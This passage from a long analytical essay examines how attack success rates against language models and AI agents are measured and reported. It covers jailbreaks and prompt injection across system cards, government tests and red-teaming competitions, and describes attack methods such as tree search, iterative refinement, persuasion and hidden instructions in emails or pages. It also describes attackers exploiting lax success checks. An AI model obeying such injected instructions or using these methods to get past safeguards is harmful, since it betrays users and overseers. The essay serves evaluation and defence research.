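Deciding between the two distributions would take more objectives, more attempts and a better judge. Testers would mainly need to measure whether the local exponent levels off or keeps rising when only a small share of objectives survives. Measuring a surviving share of 1% with a 10% relative standard error takes about 100 survivors, and hence about 10,000 objectives; Biroli's 400 would leave four survivors. Each objective would need thousands of attempts, and someone would have to read the supposed successes on the hardest ones. Meanwhile, a cautious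 tester can compute both forecasts and treat the gap between them as part of the uncertainty.

### Forecasting the most vulnerable requests

A company with millions of users may instead worry about whether any of a very large number of requests will draw out a dangerous answer. That depends on the requests most likely to succeed, at the opposite end of the distribution from the hard objectives that slow the rise of ASR@k. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, measured each request's probability p of producing a harmful output and forecast the highest p in a much larger sample.

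They converted each probability p to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the score exceeded by one request in n should rise linearly with log n. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to larger n.

Jones and colleagues tested four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts of misuse fell within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all sample sizes, 72% of the forecasts of the highest p were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The line is fitted to ten requests, and a different sample can easily change which ten. To save computation, most of the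 tests measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which is only a rough proxy for how often the model would give useful help.

### When extrapolation is justified

All these forecasts assume that attempts are independent. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a hundred supposedly separate attempts in their own data were near-copies of one attempt, and they recommend counting distinct responses as a check. Partial repetition also matters. Suppose one variation of a request in ten always works and the others never do. A hundred responses to one randomly chosen variation have a 10% chance of including a success, while a hundred different variations will almost certainly include one. Testers therefore can't use repeated responses to the same variation to forecast how well new variations would work.

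The forecast also assumes that the attacker does not learn between attempts. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude adaptive attacks from their method, and Biroli excludes attacks that refine a prompt step by step. An attacker who improves will succeed more often than forecast, while one who settles into a single pattern, as the trained attackers in Tava's experiments did, may succeed less often.

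The sample needs to include the hardest objectives in about the right proportion. If 1% of the relevant objectives are especially resistant, a random sample of 159 has a 20% chance of containing none of them. Feng and colleagues found that SABER's average error grew from 1.7 to 2.9 points when they fitted it on 40 of their 159 objectives. In a simulation with a fixed total number of attempts, they estimated α most precisely with about 10 attempts on each of 1,000 objectives, so a tester with a limited budget often gains more from adding objectives than from making more attempts on each one.

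Some objectives may be impossible for a given attack, for example because a filter always blocks them. The Beta and log-normal distributions don't allow for this, so both curves eventually reach 100%. Feng and colleagues suggest an extension in which a share π of objectives can never be broken and the curve levels off at 1 − π. In the earlier example, if a fifth of all objectives were impossible and α stayed at 0.3 for the rest, ASR@1,000 would be 60% instead of 70%. But it is hard to distinguish, from a hundred attempts, an impossible objective from one with a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking on each attempt, which would remain unbroken 99% of the time. After 10,000 attempts, the possible objective would have broken 63% of the time.

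This uncertainty is greatest for models that are hard to break, whose developers most need a forecast. SABER's tests used an 8-billion-parameter open model and GPT-4.1-mini, and in every setting, attacks succeeded on more than half of the requests within 100 attempts. If all 100 attempts failed for nearly every request, the estimate of α would depend on the few requests where an attack succeeded, and no experiment here has tested a forecast under those conditions.

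## Published figures from laboratories, government institutes and competitions

Developers, government institutes and competition organizers publish most of the figures the public sees on how well models resist attack. Many recent figures concern prompt injection against AI agents, which are models that can use tools, for example to send messages or run code. In prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the agent obeys it as if it came from the user. In these tests an objective is usually a harmful action within a simulated task, which the publishers call a scenario.

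### Success by number of attempts

Anthropic gives success rates for several numbers of attempts in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every scenario had a 4.7% chance of breaking on each independent attempt, the later figures would be

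$$1-(1-0.047)^{10}=38\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-(1-0.047)^{100}=99\%$$

The reported figures are lower, so the scenarios must differ in difficulty unless the attempts were near-copies of one another. A simple mix, in which each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success on 63% of the scenarios and no chance on the rest, fits almost exactly, giving rates of 4.7%, 34.0% and 63.0%. As with the earlier forecasts, though, a hundred attempts can't distinguish no chance from a chance of 1 in 10,000, which would raise ASR@10,000 from 63% to about 86%.

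The Decoder describes the attacks as "very strong" prompt injections. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, the security company Gray Swan ran the test with its Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. Gray Swan took attacks from a public competition and kept those that worked on several models, so the test measures resistance to proven attacks, not to an attacker who studies Opus 4.5 in particular. Anthropic published one curve for hidden instructions alone and a second, with higher success rates, that also includes attacks typed directly to the model. The Decoder doesn't state which curve its figures come from, so 63% may not be the rate for hidden instructions.

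The size of the attack collection also limits the curve. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the 2025 paper on the competition, describes a collection of 4,700 attacks for 44 scenarios, or about 107 per scenario. If Gray Swan used a similar number for Opus 4.5, a hundred attempts would have used nearly all the attacks for a scenario, and the curve would have to flatten soon afterwards regardless of the model's real weaknesses.

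For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% with fifteen. The second figure is about a thirtieth of the 63.0% for Opus 4.5, but the two are not directly comparable because Anthropic changed both the benchmark and the maximum number of attempts. It retired ART because its models were scoring close to the best possible result, and replaced it with Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks.

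A fairer comparison is with Opus 4.8, which had a rate of 5.5% with fifteen attempts on the same benchmark. Even this comparison uses only 28 scenarios. If they count equally, 2.0% is equivalent to about half a scenario and 5.5% to one and a half, so a single scenario could account for the whole difference. The lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a rate of 20.0%, is equivalent to five scenarios. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and other companies' models through their public services, which may include safeguards. This difference would, if anything, favour the competitors.

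The choice of attacks could favour either side. Gray Swan's competition included Gemini 3.1 Pro, so some attacks may have been collected because they beat that model, and Anthropic marks Gemini's result as not directly comparable. The collection also favours attacks that work on many models, so it may leave out weaknesses specific to Claude.

Anthropic still uses the benchmark. In its September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls that model its most robust to date on IPI.

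### Attempts and scenarios in the same test

The Opus 5 card also reports tests with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which made 200 attempts on each scenario. Anthropic counts 2,800 attempts for 14 scenarios, so Shade evidently continued after its first success, and the per-attempt rates are free of the bias from first-success stopping. Some of the tests added probes, which inspect material for injected instructions before the model acts on it. These are some of the results with extended thinking switched on:

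| Test | Model | Probes | Successful attempts | Broken scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 5 | No | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Coding | Opus 5 | Yes | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Coding | Sonnet 5 | Yes | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |
| Coding | Mythos 5 | No | 0.45% | 8 of 40 |
| Coding | Mythos 5 | Yes | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | No | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |

With probes, Sonnet 5 looks safer than Opus 5 by attempts but less safe by scenarios. Converted to counts, the results are 7 successes for Shade across 5 scenarios on Sonnet 5 and 14 across 4 on Opus 5. The difference of one scenario could easily be luck. The Mythos 5 results suggest how large such chance differences can be. Adding probes there reduced successes from 36 to 33 but raised the number of broken scenarios from 8 to 11, and the probes are unlikely to have created new weaknesses.

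In the computer-use test, all 15 of Shade's successes against Opus 5 came from one scenario, which works out to a 7.5% success rate there. The 0.54% average across all 14 scenarios is well below that rate, but above the zero rate in the other 13.

The drop in the coding test from 7.03% for Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5 may come partly from how the attacker was trained. Gray Swan had trained the coding attacker on the same scenarios with "a previous set of models", which Anthropic doesn't name. If Opus 4.8 was one of them, the attacks fitted it better than they fitted Opus 5.

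In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic reported similar results for coding with extended thinking, labelling the 0.3% rate "1 attempt" and the 10.0% rate "200 attempts". If the test had 40 scenarios, as the later one did, a true first-attempt rate could only be zero or at least 2.5%, so the 0.3% is probably an average over all 200 attempts. For an attacker that improves with each attempt, that average could be well above its chance on the first try. VentureBeat similarly reported that a single attempt on Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time, rising to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. In a test with 14 scenarios, 78.6% would mean that attacks succeeded in 11.

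In Anthropic's browser tests of Opus 4.5, the denominator depended on the model's behaviour. Anthropic divided successful attacks by the attacks each model encountered, because models navigate websites differently. This rule leaves out attacks that a model avoids by never opening the page with the hidden instruction. On a web page about its defences, Anthropic gives a success rate for Opus 4.5 in its browser extension of 8.0% without safeguards and 1.4% with improved safeguards, each based on about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. The Opus 5 test instead uses 129 scenarios chosen so that the model always encounters the attack.

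The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on a success rate of zero across those 129 scenarios. Anthropic obtained the zero with auto mode, which combines the probes with a filter that blocks dangerous actions. Without these safeguards, attackers broke 11 of the scenarios on Opus 5 and 71 on Mythos 5. With auto mode, they broke none on either model, so the zero is mainly evidence about auto mode. The attackers also had only ten attempts per scenario. Even with no breaks in 129 scenarios, the true share of breakable scenarios of this kind could be as high as 2.3% (the upper 95% limit).

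Other developers appear to have disclosed less. In February 2026, VentureBeat described Anthropic as the only developer publishing such numbers. In a later article on the Opus 4.8 card, it wrote that other companies' cards did not break down prompt injection results by setting, such as coding or browsing. Both articles predate the Opus 5 card, and OpenAI or Google may have disclosed more since.

### Repeated and tailored attacks in CAISI's tests

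The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured separately how much attackers gain by repeating an attack and by tailoring it to a model. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, describes CAISI's tests of an agent based on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers used AgentDojo, an open-source set of simulated environments in which an agent encounters a malicious instruction while performing an ordinary task for a user.

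For five malicious tasks, a single attempt succeeded 57% of the time on average. When the testers made 25 attempts with each attack, the average rose to 80%. If every attempt had a 57% chance of success, the average would have risen to almost 100%, so some combinations of task and attack must have failed nearly every time. Because the testers repeated the same attacks, the increase comes from randomness in the agent's behaviour, and an attacker who also varied the attacks might do better. The average also gives sending a harmless email the same weight as stealing files and demanding a ransom, so CAISI recommends looking at each task separately.

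For the second experiment, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed attacks for this model on a random subset of the ordinary tasks in one environment, then tested them on tasks they had set aside. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the best new one 81%. Because the test tasks were separate, it is unlikely that the new attack worked only on the tasks used to develop it, and the new attacks also worked in the other three environments. Choosing the best of several attacks may have slightly inflated the new success rate through the winner's curse, but not enough to explain a gap of 70 points.

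CAISI doesn't report how many attacks the red team tried or how long it worked, so the 81% comes from a search of unknown size. The result still shows that testing only with old attacks can be misleading. The October version resisted them much better than its predecessor had, which would have made the upgrade look far more secure than it was against attackers who adapted.

### Prizes as a form of allocation

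Contestants in a public competition choose their own attacks, and the prizes influence where they spend their effort. Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran the competition behind ART in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and achieved about 62,000 breaks. Every model broke on all 44 scenarios, so the per-scenario break rate couldn't rank them. Gray Swan (2025) instead ranked them by breaks divided by chats, which ranged from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking to 6.49% for Llama 3.3 70B.

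The prizes totalled $171,800. The main leaderboard ranked contestants by unique breaks and then by speed, and other prizes rewarded the number of breaks and the first break of a particular model on a particular scenario. The five leaders tied at 924 unique breaks, which is 21 times 44, so they may have broken every combination of model and scenario that counted.

A contestant trying to climb that leaderboard had good reason to stop at the first success and move on to an unbroken combination. As shown earlier, stopping at the first success gives hard objectives more weight in the pooled rate. The three models with the lowest success rates received an average of 109,000 chats, compared with 66,000 for the three with the highest. This is consistent with contestants moving on after a success and needing longer to break the resistant models. But the prizes for quantity may have encouraged some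 contestants to repeat easy breaks, and Gray Swan doesn't state whether its totals include repeat breaks by the same person.

Uneven effort between models made little difference to the overall rate, which is 3.5% when all the chats are pooled and 3.6% as a plain average of the 22 models' rates. Uneven effort between scenarios could have mattered more, because it affects each model's rate, but Gray Swan's results page has no counts by scenario.

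Gray Swan released the scenarios in four weekly waves and added two models near the end of the competition. One of them, OpenAI's o3, had a rate of 2.50% over 13,958 chats. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that o3's late arrival may have inflated this rate, presumably because contestants had already learned which attacks worked. The models ranked directly above and below o3 had rates of 2.44% and 2.56%, so little can be concluded from its exact rank.

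The paper also gives an average success rate of 12.7%, although no model's rate in Gray Swan's ranking exceeds 6.49%. No weighting of those rates could produce 12.7%, so the average must use a different denominator or be an average of the rates for individual scenarios. The paper doesn't specify which. In the same table, the rate is 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for hidden instructions. Weighting the two types equally would give 16.4%, so the 12.7% average also depends on the mix of attack types.

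Appeals may have raised the rates slightly. An automated judge made the first decision, and human experts reviewed appeals. Contestants had a reason to appeal when the judge rejected a real break, but none when it accepted a false one.

### A competition with two denominators

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a second Gray Swan competition in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Over three weeks, 464 participants attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000. To count as a success, an attack generally had to make the agent perform the harmful action and hide this from the user. In the published data, every attempt is a chat, and an attempt is also a submission if the participant saw the response and then asked the judges to score it. There were 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes.

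In the later competition, the success rate was 3.2% of chats or 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues divide by chats, which gives model rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dividing by chats counts every unsubmitted chat as a failure, even if the attack worked, so the rate partly depends on which successes participants had a reason to submit. The first competition's rate was 12.7%, close to 12.8%, so the earlier paper may have divided by submissions.

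Dziemian and colleagues removed repeated attacks that had the same text, model and scenario. This stops contestants from inflating the totals by resending a successful attack, but an attack with one changed character still counts as new. Removing repeats also discards evidence about how reliably each attack works.

The paper doesn't explain how the prize money was divided. Gemini, the weaker model, received 19,600 attempts, while Opus received 12,000. Reputation can't explain the difference, because each participant saw the models under random false names, but participants could still notice which model was easier to break. The top 50 participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so one person's discovery of an effective template could change a model's rate. The success counts of several models did rise faster for a while between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts.

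CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that the models differed sharply in how many successful attacks participants found. This is convincing for the extremes. The seventeenfold gap between Opus and Gemini is too large to attribute to uneven effort, and participants broke Opus on only 13 of 37 scenarios but Gemini on all 37. Smaller gaps are harder to interpret because the models weren't all tested on the same scenarios or in the same waves. Three of the 13 models can't process images, so they weren't tested on computer-use scenarios, where Gemini's rate was 16.2%, compared with 8.9% on other tool use. GPT-5.1 joined only for the last wave.

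### Replaying the winning attacks

After each competition, the organizers ran a common set of successful attacks on all the models they were comparing, which removes the differences in effort. The first replay used the 4,700 ART attacks on 19 models. A single attack broke 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attacks broke nearly all of them on most models. These rates are much higher than the 1.5% to 6.5% in the competition because the set contains only attacks that had already worked on some model.

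The second replay used 2,679 previously successful attacks on the 13 competition models and two others, omitting computer-use attacks for models without image support. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the least resistant model in the competition, but in the replay, attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini, 51% on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier and 53% on Qwen3 VL. Opus 4.5 was again the most resistant, with 2.5% of attacks succeeding.

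Results on a common set of attacks still depend on which models those attacks first beat. Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each model and scenario, so more of the set came from attacks on models that broke more often, with 344 from successes against Gemini and only 44 from successes against Opus. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus, while those that had beaten Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on it more than 10% of the time. A set drawn only from successful attacks on Sonnet would have given Opus an attack success rate at least four times as high as the common set did.

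Each model in the competition was also tested on the attacks selected because they had beaten it. For Opus, 2.5% of 2,679 is about 67 successes. At least half of the 44 attacks selected against Opus worked again, accounting for about 22 or more of the 67. Without those 44 attacks, its rate would be 1.7% or lower. The two models that had not taken part in the competition faced no attacks selected this way, so they look slightly safer than they would have if they had taken part.

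The reruns also show that a recorded break can involve a lot of luck, since many attacks failed when the organizers repeated them on the models those attacks had originally beaten. Dziemian and colleagues ran each attack only once per model and recommend several runs in future.

### What the publishers disclose

The publishers differ in how much they state about stopping, the mix of attacks and the denominator:

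| Source and test | When attempts stopped | Mix of attacks | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.5 on ART | After 1, 10 or 100 attempts | Attacks that transfer well; number not stated | Not stated in the card; scenarios in the original benchmark |
| Anthropic, Opus 5 on IPI | After 1, 10 or 15 attempts | 1,130 attacks that transfer well | Chance of success within the limit, on 28 scenarios |
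| Anthropic, Opus 5 with Shade | After 200 attempts per scenario | One automated attacker; mix of methods not stated | Attempts and scenarios, both reported |
| CAISI, repeated attacks | After 25 attempts | Same attacks repeated; not named | Average over five tasks; number of trials not stated |
| CAISI, tailored attacks | Not stated for the development stage | Best old attack and best new one | Tasks set aside for testing; number not stated |
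| Gray Swan, first competition | When participants chose | Chosen by participants | Chats |
| Dziemian and colleagues, second competition | When participants chose | Chosen by participants; 27 strategies identified afterwards | Chats, without exact repeats |

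## Two automated campaigns recomputed from their counts

Few publishers give the counts a reader needs to separate a model's weaknesses from the testers' decisions, but the reports on two automated campaigns from 2026 include enough of them to try. In one campaign, the testers used a nearly useless kind of attack tens of thousands of times on two models and never on the third. In the other, the testers used the same plan on every model, but the number of successes depended on how strict the automatic check was.

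### Attacks that only two of three models faced

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 objectives in ten categories of harm. An open model without safety training wrote most of the attacks, which fall into four families. Tree search, described earlier, develops candidate prompts over three levels. Iterative refinement rewrites a prompt after each refusal, for up to 12 rounds in 8 parallel streams, and stops early once an automatic scorer records a success. Persuasion rewords the request once, without feedback. Static disguises apply one of six fixed transformations, such as an encoding, to the request.

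Five judge models from five companies then reread every response the scorer had flagged, and Franco counted a success only if at least four of them found the response harmful. Franco published all the rows below except the pooled one:

| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 667 of 7,826 (8.52%) | 393 of 7,826 (5.02%) | 685 of 7,826 (8.75%) |
| Iterative refinement | 333 of 4,346 (7.66%) | 177 of 3,766 (4.70%) | Not run to completion |
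| Persuasion | 235 of 7,826 (3.00%) | 33 of 7,826 (0.42%) | 597 of 7,826 (7.63%) |
| Static disguises | 80 of 46,956 (0.17%) | 17 of 46,956 (0.04%) | Not run |
| All attempts pooled | 1,315 of 66,954 (1.96%) | 620 of 66,374 (0.93%) | 1,282 of 15,652 (8.19%) |
| Tree search and persuasion only | 902 of 15,652 (5.76%) | 426 of 15,652 (2.72%) | 1,282 of 15,652 (8.19%) |

The pooled success rate against Fable 5.1 is more than four times the rate against Opus 4.8, but the ratio is 1.4 on the two attack families used on all three models. The difference between these ratios comes almost entirely from the static disguises, which make up 70% of the attempts on Opus 4.8 but 6% of the successes. If Franco had also made 46,956 such attempts on Fable 5.1 and all had failed, the pooled rate for Fable 5.1 would have been 2.0%, about the same as for Opus 4.8. This is the attack-mix effect described earlier,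 but here the mix came from decisions about which campaigns to run, not from an adaptive rule.

The raw totals mislead in the opposite direction. Attacks succeeded 1,315 times against Opus 4.8 and 1,282 times against Fable 5.1, so Opus 4.8 looks slightly weaker, but it faced more than four times as many attempts. Franco warns against comparing these totals and bases the three-way comparisons on the two shared families.

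Even the ratio of 1.4 depends on the mix of attacks. Fable 5.1 had 380 more successes than Opus 4.8 on the shared families, and 362 of those came from persuasion. Under tree search, the two models differ by 18 successes in 7,826, which could easily be chance. With three tree searches for every persuasion attempt, the ratio would be about 1.2.

The pooled rate also combines different units. For tree search, the number of attempts equals the number of objectives, so an "attempt" in the table is apparently a whole search. A refinement search could use up to 96 prompts if every stream ran for all 12 rounds, whereas a static attempt is a single prompt. The 8.52% for tree search is therefore a rate per objective, and the 0.17% for static disguises is a rate per disguise. On Opus 4.8, the disguises succeeded on at most 80 of 7,826 objectives, or 1.0%.

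### Partial coverage and a new attacker

Iterative refinement covered 38 of the 55 harm subcategories on Opus 4.8 and 27 on Fable 5, where a routing bug halted the campaign. Franco abandoned iterative refinement on Fable 5.1 because of the cost, after the credit ran out during the first attempt.

Franco calls both the 177 successes and the 4.70% rate on Fable 5 lower bounds. The count is a lower bound, since finishing the campaign could only have added successes. But the rate could have fallen if the remaining objectives were harder to achieve, and it would have been 2.3% if the attacks on all of them had failed. The tree-search results suggest that the rate would have risen instead, because tree search against Fable 5 succeeded on about 6.5% of objectives in the five categories that refinement never reached and 3.7% in the other five.

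The model with the lower refinement success rate also differs by category, which the overall rates don't show. In the ethical and social category, refinement succeeded on 6.4% of objectives against Opus 4.8 and 9.2% against Fable 5. In cybersecurity, it succeeded on 18.5% against Opus 4.8 and 0.3% against Fable 5. Cybersecurity accounted for 134 of the 333 successes against Opus 4.8, so the choice of categories could determine which model looks safer.

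Fable 5.1's higher rates may also partly reflect a better attacker. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models and used a newer attacking model, because the first was no longer the strongest available. The scorer that guides the tree search changed as well.

Franco makes a good argument that a better attacker can't explain every difference between the Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 results. A better attacker should not make a model look safer, but tree search's success rate on child-safety objectives fell from 10.2% against Fable 5 to 5.5% against Fable 5.1. Franco also expects a better attacker to help every attack family about equally, whereas success rates rose much more for persuasion. This argument is less convincing because persuasion gets one try without feedback, so the attacker's writing skill may matter more there.

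Franco concludes that the direction of the difference between the two Fable models is defensible but its size is not. That seems right, since the success rate for persuasion is 18 times as high on Fable 5.1. The 1.4-fold gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 is less certain. In He and colleagues' equal-budget experiments, changing the helper model more than doubled one attack's success rate, and a much smaller effect could produce this gap. Rerunning the older models with the newer attacker would show whether the change of attacker explains it, but Franco has not done so.

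### Rates among answered attempts

Because empty replies count as resistance, and Fable 5 gave so many of them, Franco also computed success rates among the attempts that each model answered:

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, all attempts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Tree search, answered attempts | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, all attempts | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
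| Persuasion, answered attempts | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Under tree search, Fable 5's large advantage over Opus 4.8 nearly disappears. Franco infers that the advantage came mostly from declining to reply. Under persuasion the three models remain far apart, and Franco concludes that they differ mainly in their resistance to persuasive framing. (The limitations section puts the tree-search gap between the two Fable models at exactly zero among answered attempts, which contradicts the 9.74% and 12.07% in the results.)

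However, the conditional rates cover different sets of attempts, because each model's refusals determine which attempts are counted. Suppose a model answers 1,000 requests and gives harmful answers to 100 of them, a rate of 10%. A filter that blocked 400 of the harmless exchanges would raise the rate among answered requests to 16.7%, although the number of harmful answers would still be 100. If the filter instead blocked 60 harmful exchanges and 340 harmless ones, the rate would fall to 6.7%. The conditional rate therefore depends both on how accurately the model or its filter blocks harmful exchanges and on how the model behaves when it answers.

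A fairer comparison would use only the attempts that all three models answered. This would work for persuasion if the models had received the same prompts, but in a tree search later prompts depend on the model's replies.

### How a judge's mistake ends a search

The panel upheld only 15.5% of the successes that the scorer had flagged in the refinement campaign against Opus 4.8. Since 333 survived, the scorer must have flagged about 2,150 of the 4,346 searches, and the panel must have overturned about 1,800 of those flags. If a flag ended the whole search and not just one of its eight streams, each overturned flag was a false stop, ending a search that might otherwise have found a real success. Nguyen and colleagues make the general point that using a judge to decide when to stop changes which responses the model generates.

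A scorer can cause this many false stops while being right about nearly every response. If it wrongly flags a share f of failed attempts, independently each time, the chance of at least one false flag in k failed attempts is

$$1-(1-f)^k$$

With f = 0.6% and k = 96, the chance of at least one false flag is 44%. The panel overturned a flag in about 42% of the refinement searches on Opus 4.8, so an error rate of about 0.6% could explain the result. The panel upheld a much larger share of the same scorer's flags, 54.4%, in tree search on Opus 4.8. A tree search generates fewer responses, at most 36 with Franco's settings, so there are fewer chances for a false flag.

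*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports judges' false-positive rates separately because false positives directly inflate the measured attack success rate. When a false positive also ends the search, removing it afterwards leads to an error in the opposite direction. Suppose each attempt succeeds with chance p, the judge catches every success, and testers stop at the first flag or after K attempts. The chance of a flag on each attempt is q = p + f(1 − p), and a share p/q of the flags are correct. This gives three different rates:

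$$\text{flagged}=1-(1-q)^K,\qquad \text{upheld}=\frac{p}{q}\left[1-(1-q)^K\right],\qquad \text{true ASR@}K=1-(1-p)^K$$

For an objective with p = 1% and a cap of 100 attempts, they are:

| False-positive rate f | Flagged | Upheld after review | True ASR@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.4% | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| 0.5% | 77.8% | 52.1% | 63.4% |
| 1% | 86.6% | 43.5% | 63.4% |
| 2% | 95.1% | 31.9% | 63.4% |

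The flagged rate is too high and the upheld rate too low, even if the reviewers make no mistakes. The size of the error can differ between models. If two models have the same p but one gives harmless answers that look more suspicious, that model will have more false stops and appear safer after review. A model that often returns nothing should have fewer false stops, because an empty reply contains nothing to flag. This may help explain why the scorer flagged about 16% of refinement searches on Fable 5, compared with 49% on Opus 4.8.

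Missed successes distort the measured rate less because the search continues and may succeed again. In the same example, a judge with no false positives that catches only 80% of successes would give an ASR@100 of 55.2%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured how often people agree with such flags. An automatic judge flagged responses from five attacks on four open models, and people labelled 6,642 of those responses. They found 1,437 harmful, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses.) On a balanced subset of these responses, four other judges did little better than chance. One judge had already flagged every response in the subset, so judges are probably more accurate on ordinary responses, most of which are plain refusals, but the flagged responses are the ones that matter when a flag ends a search.

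In one of the paper's comparisons, an attack that tries up to 10,000 random variations had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest after it. The correction multiplies the flagged rate by the share of flags that are correct, to give the upheld rate in the table above. The upheld rate is therefore too low if the search stopped at its first flag.

A better remedy is to collect several flagged responses per objective before stopping, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends. If each flag had an independent 15.5% chance of being correct, five flags would include at least one real success 57% of the time, and fourteen would do so 90% of the time. Some objectives may never yield a real success, however many flags the campaign collects.

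Adding more judges is less reliable. On several objectives, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were mostly wrong when compared with the human labels. Franco's panel uses newer and stronger models, but nobody has checked its verdicts against human labels at scale. One of its members was also much stricter than the rest, upholding 20.0% of the flags while the other four upheld between 58.3% and 66.5%. On the shared families, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 have nearly equal rates if two votes are enough (9.91% and 9.75%), but Fable 5.1's rate is three times as high if the verdict must be unanimous (4.11% against 1.37%). Fable 5 has the lowest rate at every threshold.

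### Limits on what the false stops could hide

Without rerunning the searches, a reader can calculate a range for what the success rate would have been with no false stops. The rate is lowest if every falsely stopped search would have failed, and highest if every one would have succeeded. For refinement, the range is 7.7% to 49.4% on Opus 4.8 and 4.7% to 15.9% on Fable 5. If each falsely stopped search on Opus 4.8 had the same 7.66% chance of success as a new one, the rate would be about 10.9%. The true chance could be higher, because a response that triggered the scorer may mean that the attack was close to succeeding.

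False stops may also affect the comparison on the shared families. Franco mentions early stopping when describing refinement, but elsewhere says that the scorer decides when attacks in general stop. If tree searches also ended at the first flag, the brackets for the shared families are 5.8% to 9.3% for Opus 4.8, 2.7% to 4.4% for Fable 5 and 8.2% to 8.5% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5 would remain the most resistant of the three, but the order of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 could reverse. The bracket for Fable 5.1 is narrow because the panel upheld 93.8% of the flags from its tree searches, which had a different scorer.

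These brackets assume that the scorer missed no real successes. The panel saw only flagged responses, so it could remove false successes but not find missed ones.

### Fifteen rounds against three models

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, July 2026) avoided uneven coverage by giving every model the same plan. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked all three models, including itself, in 21 scenarios with five runs per combination, for a total of 945 runs. Each run lasts up to 15 rounds. The attacker sees the defender's earlier replies, but the defender starts each round without that history. A program checks whether the harmful outcome appears in the relevant part of the defender's structured output, such as the field that approves or rejects a piece of code.

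Attacks had succeeded in 3 runs (0.32%) after one round and in 78 (8.25%) after fifteen. If attackers had just repeated the first-round attack independently, with an average success chance of 0.32% each time, they would have succeeded in at most 4.7% of runs, so they probably improved as they went. Three successes are too few to measure the first-round chance precisely, but a small experiment on three of the more vulnerable scenarios also suggests that attackers improved. Attackers who could read earlier replies succeeded in 18 of 60 runs, while those who couldn't read them succeeded in none of 36.

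Attacks succeeded 17 times each against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 44 times against Gemini. The tie between Opus and GPT-5.4 depends on the success check. A looser check, which only searches the output for a telltale string, counts 121 successes instead of 78, including 26 against Opus and 35 against GPT-5.4. Under that check, Opus looks safer than GPT-5.4.

The tie also depends on individual scenarios. Of the 17 successes against Opus, 9 came from one scenario, in which a coding assistant must protect a previous user's password. Without that scenario, there would be 8 successes against Opus and 16 against GPT-5.4. Without the code-approval scenario, there would be 14 against Opus and 10 against GPT-5.4. The password weakness is real, since attacks succeeded in 30 of 60 new runs on Opus and 6 of 60 on GPT-5.4. But the overall ranking depends on how many such scenarios the benchmark contains.

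Jain and colleagues also found that adaptive attackers exploit mistakes in the check. In a customer-support scenario, the attacker was supposed to make the defender pass a referral code to another customer. Attackers instead presented the code as their own reference number, and the defender repeated it back to them. A check that only looked for the code gave success rates as high as 67%, but the defender hadn't sent the code to another customer in any of the 30 supposed successes. In such cases the false-positive rate f can rise as the attacker learns which responses trigger the check, so the formula with a fixed f may understate the problem.

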